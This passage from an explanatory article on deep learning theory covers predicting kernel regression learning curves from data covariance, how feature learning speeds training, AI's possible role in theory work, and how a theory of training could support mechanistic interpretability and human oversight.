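| Features updated with G | 85.10% |
| Features updated with FACT | 85.22% |

Both versions also learned addition modulo 61 perfectly, long after they had fitted the training data, as neural networks can. But as with XOR, they reached perfect accuracy with different features.

### Predicting learning curves from the data

Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of networks, in response to critics who say it needs a theory of data more. For kernel methods, a surprisingly short description of the data is enough.

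Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025, *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*) predicted how kernel regression's test error falls as the number of examples grows, measuring only the covariance of the inputs and the target's decomposition into polynomials. Earlier theory could turn a kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions into a learning curve, but finding them for a real dataset meant building a large table of kernel values. Karkada and colleagues avoided building the table by guessing a formula for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions.

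Let γᵢ be the variance of the data along its i-th principal direction and zᵢ the coordinate in that direction, scaled to unit variance. The guess is that the eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. The polynomial with leading term z₁^a z₂^b has the eigenvalue

c_(a+b) γ₁^a γ₂^b,

where the number c_(a+b) depends on the kernel, the total degree and the typical length of the inputs. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, this number is the same for every degree. If γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.01, the eigenvalues for z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ are then in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1. The quadratic polynomial in z₁ ties with z₂, so a curved function of a high-variance direction can be as easy to learn as a linear function of a low-variance one.

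Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian inputs in certain limits, but it also worked well on three image datasets, including ImageNet. They predicted how many examples were needed to learn polynomial targets on ImageNet, including the constant factors that most theories leave out. The formula was less accurate on simpler data, such as handwritten digits and tables, whose coordinates look less Gaussian. It also failed if the kernel was too narrow or, for some kernels, if the data had too few effective dimensions.

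A kernel's features are fixed, so these results don't explain feature learning. But Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime, each on a single polynomial, using Gaussian inputs and small photographs. The training time was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the polynomial's eigenvalue. A polynomial whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another's takes about ten times as long to learn, whereas gradient flow with a fixed kernel would take 100 times as long. A lazy theory predicts the order of learning correctly but overestimates how much longer the slower polynomials take.

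This is an impressive prediction for finite nonlinear networks, but it covers when a network learns a function, not which neurons represent it. The localised features that Ingrosso and Goldt found depend on higher moments, so covariances alone can't predict them. Neural LoFi comes closer to predicting features, since it estimated when individual directions would emerge from CIFAR-10 photographs.

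### Will AI do the theory?

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues replied that theory is already useful and that AI working alone is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly. They added that safety will require some human oversight of AI, and that a theory humans can read would help them oversee it.

Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from scientists who work with AI. Karkada and colleagues worked this way in 2025, using language models for calculations, code and literature searches. They found the models faster than themselves at some tasks but prone to overconfidence, especially with proofs. One of them thanked GPT-5 for "multiple wrong attempts at proofs" that motivated the search for correct ones. This experience is weak evidence of what later models can do.

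Some open questions in learning theory are precise enough for an AI to attempt a proof, such as the conjecture that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples to learn the Random Hierarchy Model. Others, such as the discretization hypothesis and the definition of a feature, still lack a precise statement to prove. AI might help formulate these too, but that is a different task from proving an existing conjecture. The argument about oversight applies whether people or an AI find the theory.

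### What interpretability would gain

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks by identifying their features and the computations that connect them. Simon and colleagues describe it as still largely qualitative and list assumptions on which it relies:

- Features correspond to directions in a hidden layer.
- Each feature or computation is located in a particular part of the network.
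- Each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations consist of simpler ones.

A theory of training could show when each assumption holds. The second assumption can fail for single neurons, as in the networks of Jarvis and colleagues, where the neurons' roles became clear only at the level of groups.

Interpretability researchers have mostly described the features networks have learned, while a theory of training would explain why those features formed. If the theory could predict features from the data, researchers could also check their findings against its predictions. Currently, someone who finds a hundred features in a model has little independent evidence of how many are missing. Average gradients can't provide that evidence, because researchers relying on them could miss a feature like x₃x₄ that the network uses on one input in 100,000, and such rare behaviour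 may be what safety auditors are looking for.

Theorists also benefit from interpretability, because it gives them specific phenomena to explain. For example, researchers who analyzed networks trained on modular addition found that the networks represent numbers as waves. Kunin and colleagues later derived the order in which a simplified network learns these waves.
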